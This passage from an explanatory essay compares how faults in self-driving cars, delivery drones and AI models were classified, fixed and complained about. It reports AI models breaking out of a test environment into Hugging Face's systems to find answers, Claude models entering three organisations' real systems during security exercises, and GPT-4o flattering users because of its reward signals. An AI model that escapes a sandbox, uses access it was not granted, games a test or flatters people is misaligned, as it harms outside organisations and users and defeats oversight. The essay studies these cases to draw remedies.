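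Other incidents are harder to classify. Also in July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers. Krentsel and colleagues consider this partly an omission, because the task rewarded finding solutions but didn't specify that the models had to work them out inside the test environment. It was also a model gap, because the testers had wrongly assumed the environment was isolated.

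In a third case, Anthropic's Claude models were told during security exercises that they had no internet access. They did have access, because somebody had set up the test environment incorrectly. The models reached the real systems of three organisations and treated them as part of the exercise. The instructions said that the models had no internet access but didn't forbid them to use it, and the models kept acting on that statement after it had stopped matching what they could see. Krentsel and colleagues suggest adding a requirement to stop and ask when the surroundings contradict the instructions, which would fill this gap. Because a model could ignore that requirement too, they also recommend checking that the test environment is isolated before the test starts.

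The distinction depends on where the preference was written down. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged flattery, so GPT-4o's behaviour broke a written principle, but the reward signals used in training favoured flattery. Changing the weights of those signals could have corrected the behaviour, which repeating the principle in the Model Spec would not have done. Before choosing a remedy, developers need to know whether a preference was missing from the written principles, the reward or the task instructions, or was present in all three and ignored.

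### How quickly harm stops, and who can object

The two companies with the best-documented faults outside driving took very different amounts of time to respond.

| Machine | First response | Later response | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's cars | Restrictions, usually within about a day of an incident or its review | New software on every car after eight weeks to six months | Injuries |
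| Wing's drones | New flight paths, after complaints in the first weeks | Quieter propellers, demonstrated after eight months | Months of noise, and quarrels between neighbours |
| GPT-4o | New system prompt, three days after the release began | Previous version back after five days | Decisions people made on its advice |

OpenAI was quickest partly because it could restore an older version that worked. That removed the symptom, but improving the reward signals takes longer. Wing had to build a quieter drone because it had no earlier model that was quieter.

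Fast updates also spread faults quickly. OpenAI took two days to release the flattering version to a service with 500 million weekly users. Wing's noisy drones bothered only one suburb at a time, and the company chose to start its next service in one or two suburbs so it could hear from residents before expanding.

Going back to an older version also can't restore what a program has destroyed or failed to keep. If the faulty key-value store had gone into service, its developers could have replaced it in minutes, but every value customers had stored in it by then would be lost. Before release, whether the developers can undo the damage may matter more than how quickly they can replace the program.

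The people harmed often had no effective way to object. Burgess said 60% of the feedback Wing received from Bonython was positive, but couldn't tell the committee how much of that came from customers. The ACT Legislative Assembly petition *Cease Project Wing Drone Delivery Trial in Bonython ACT* (2018), which was open to residents of the whole territory, had 1,043 signatures. That is more than 20 times the maximum number of critics who could have written to Wing, although signing a petition takes less effort.

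The petitioners complained that their only formal channel for complaints was Wing itself. The territory's environmental law excluded aircraft, and the federal agency that handles aircraft noise said it covered only aircraft with pilots, according to Bonython Against Drones Action Group's submission, *Inquiry into drone delivery system in the ACT*. Residents persisted, and the committee asked the federal government to clarify the law. The committee's chair told the ACT Legislative Assembly (2019) that the minister and his department then acknowledged misreading their own noise regulations, which had covered drones all along.

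The government amended those regulations on 14 December 2021, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *Noise policy*, more than three years after the first flights over Bonython. Under the department's *Drone noise approval* process, complaints from the public, including people who have never ordered by drone, can now lead to new conditions on an operator's approval and so influence how its drones fly.

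ChatGPT's users can press thumbs-down under any answer, but the people most affected by flattery may be the least likely to do so. A friend or relative who sees the consequences has no button to press. The organisations whose systems Claude entered during test runs were not taking part in the exercise either. Anthropic found three such runs when it reviewed 141,006, and without that review the organisations might never have known whom to complain to.
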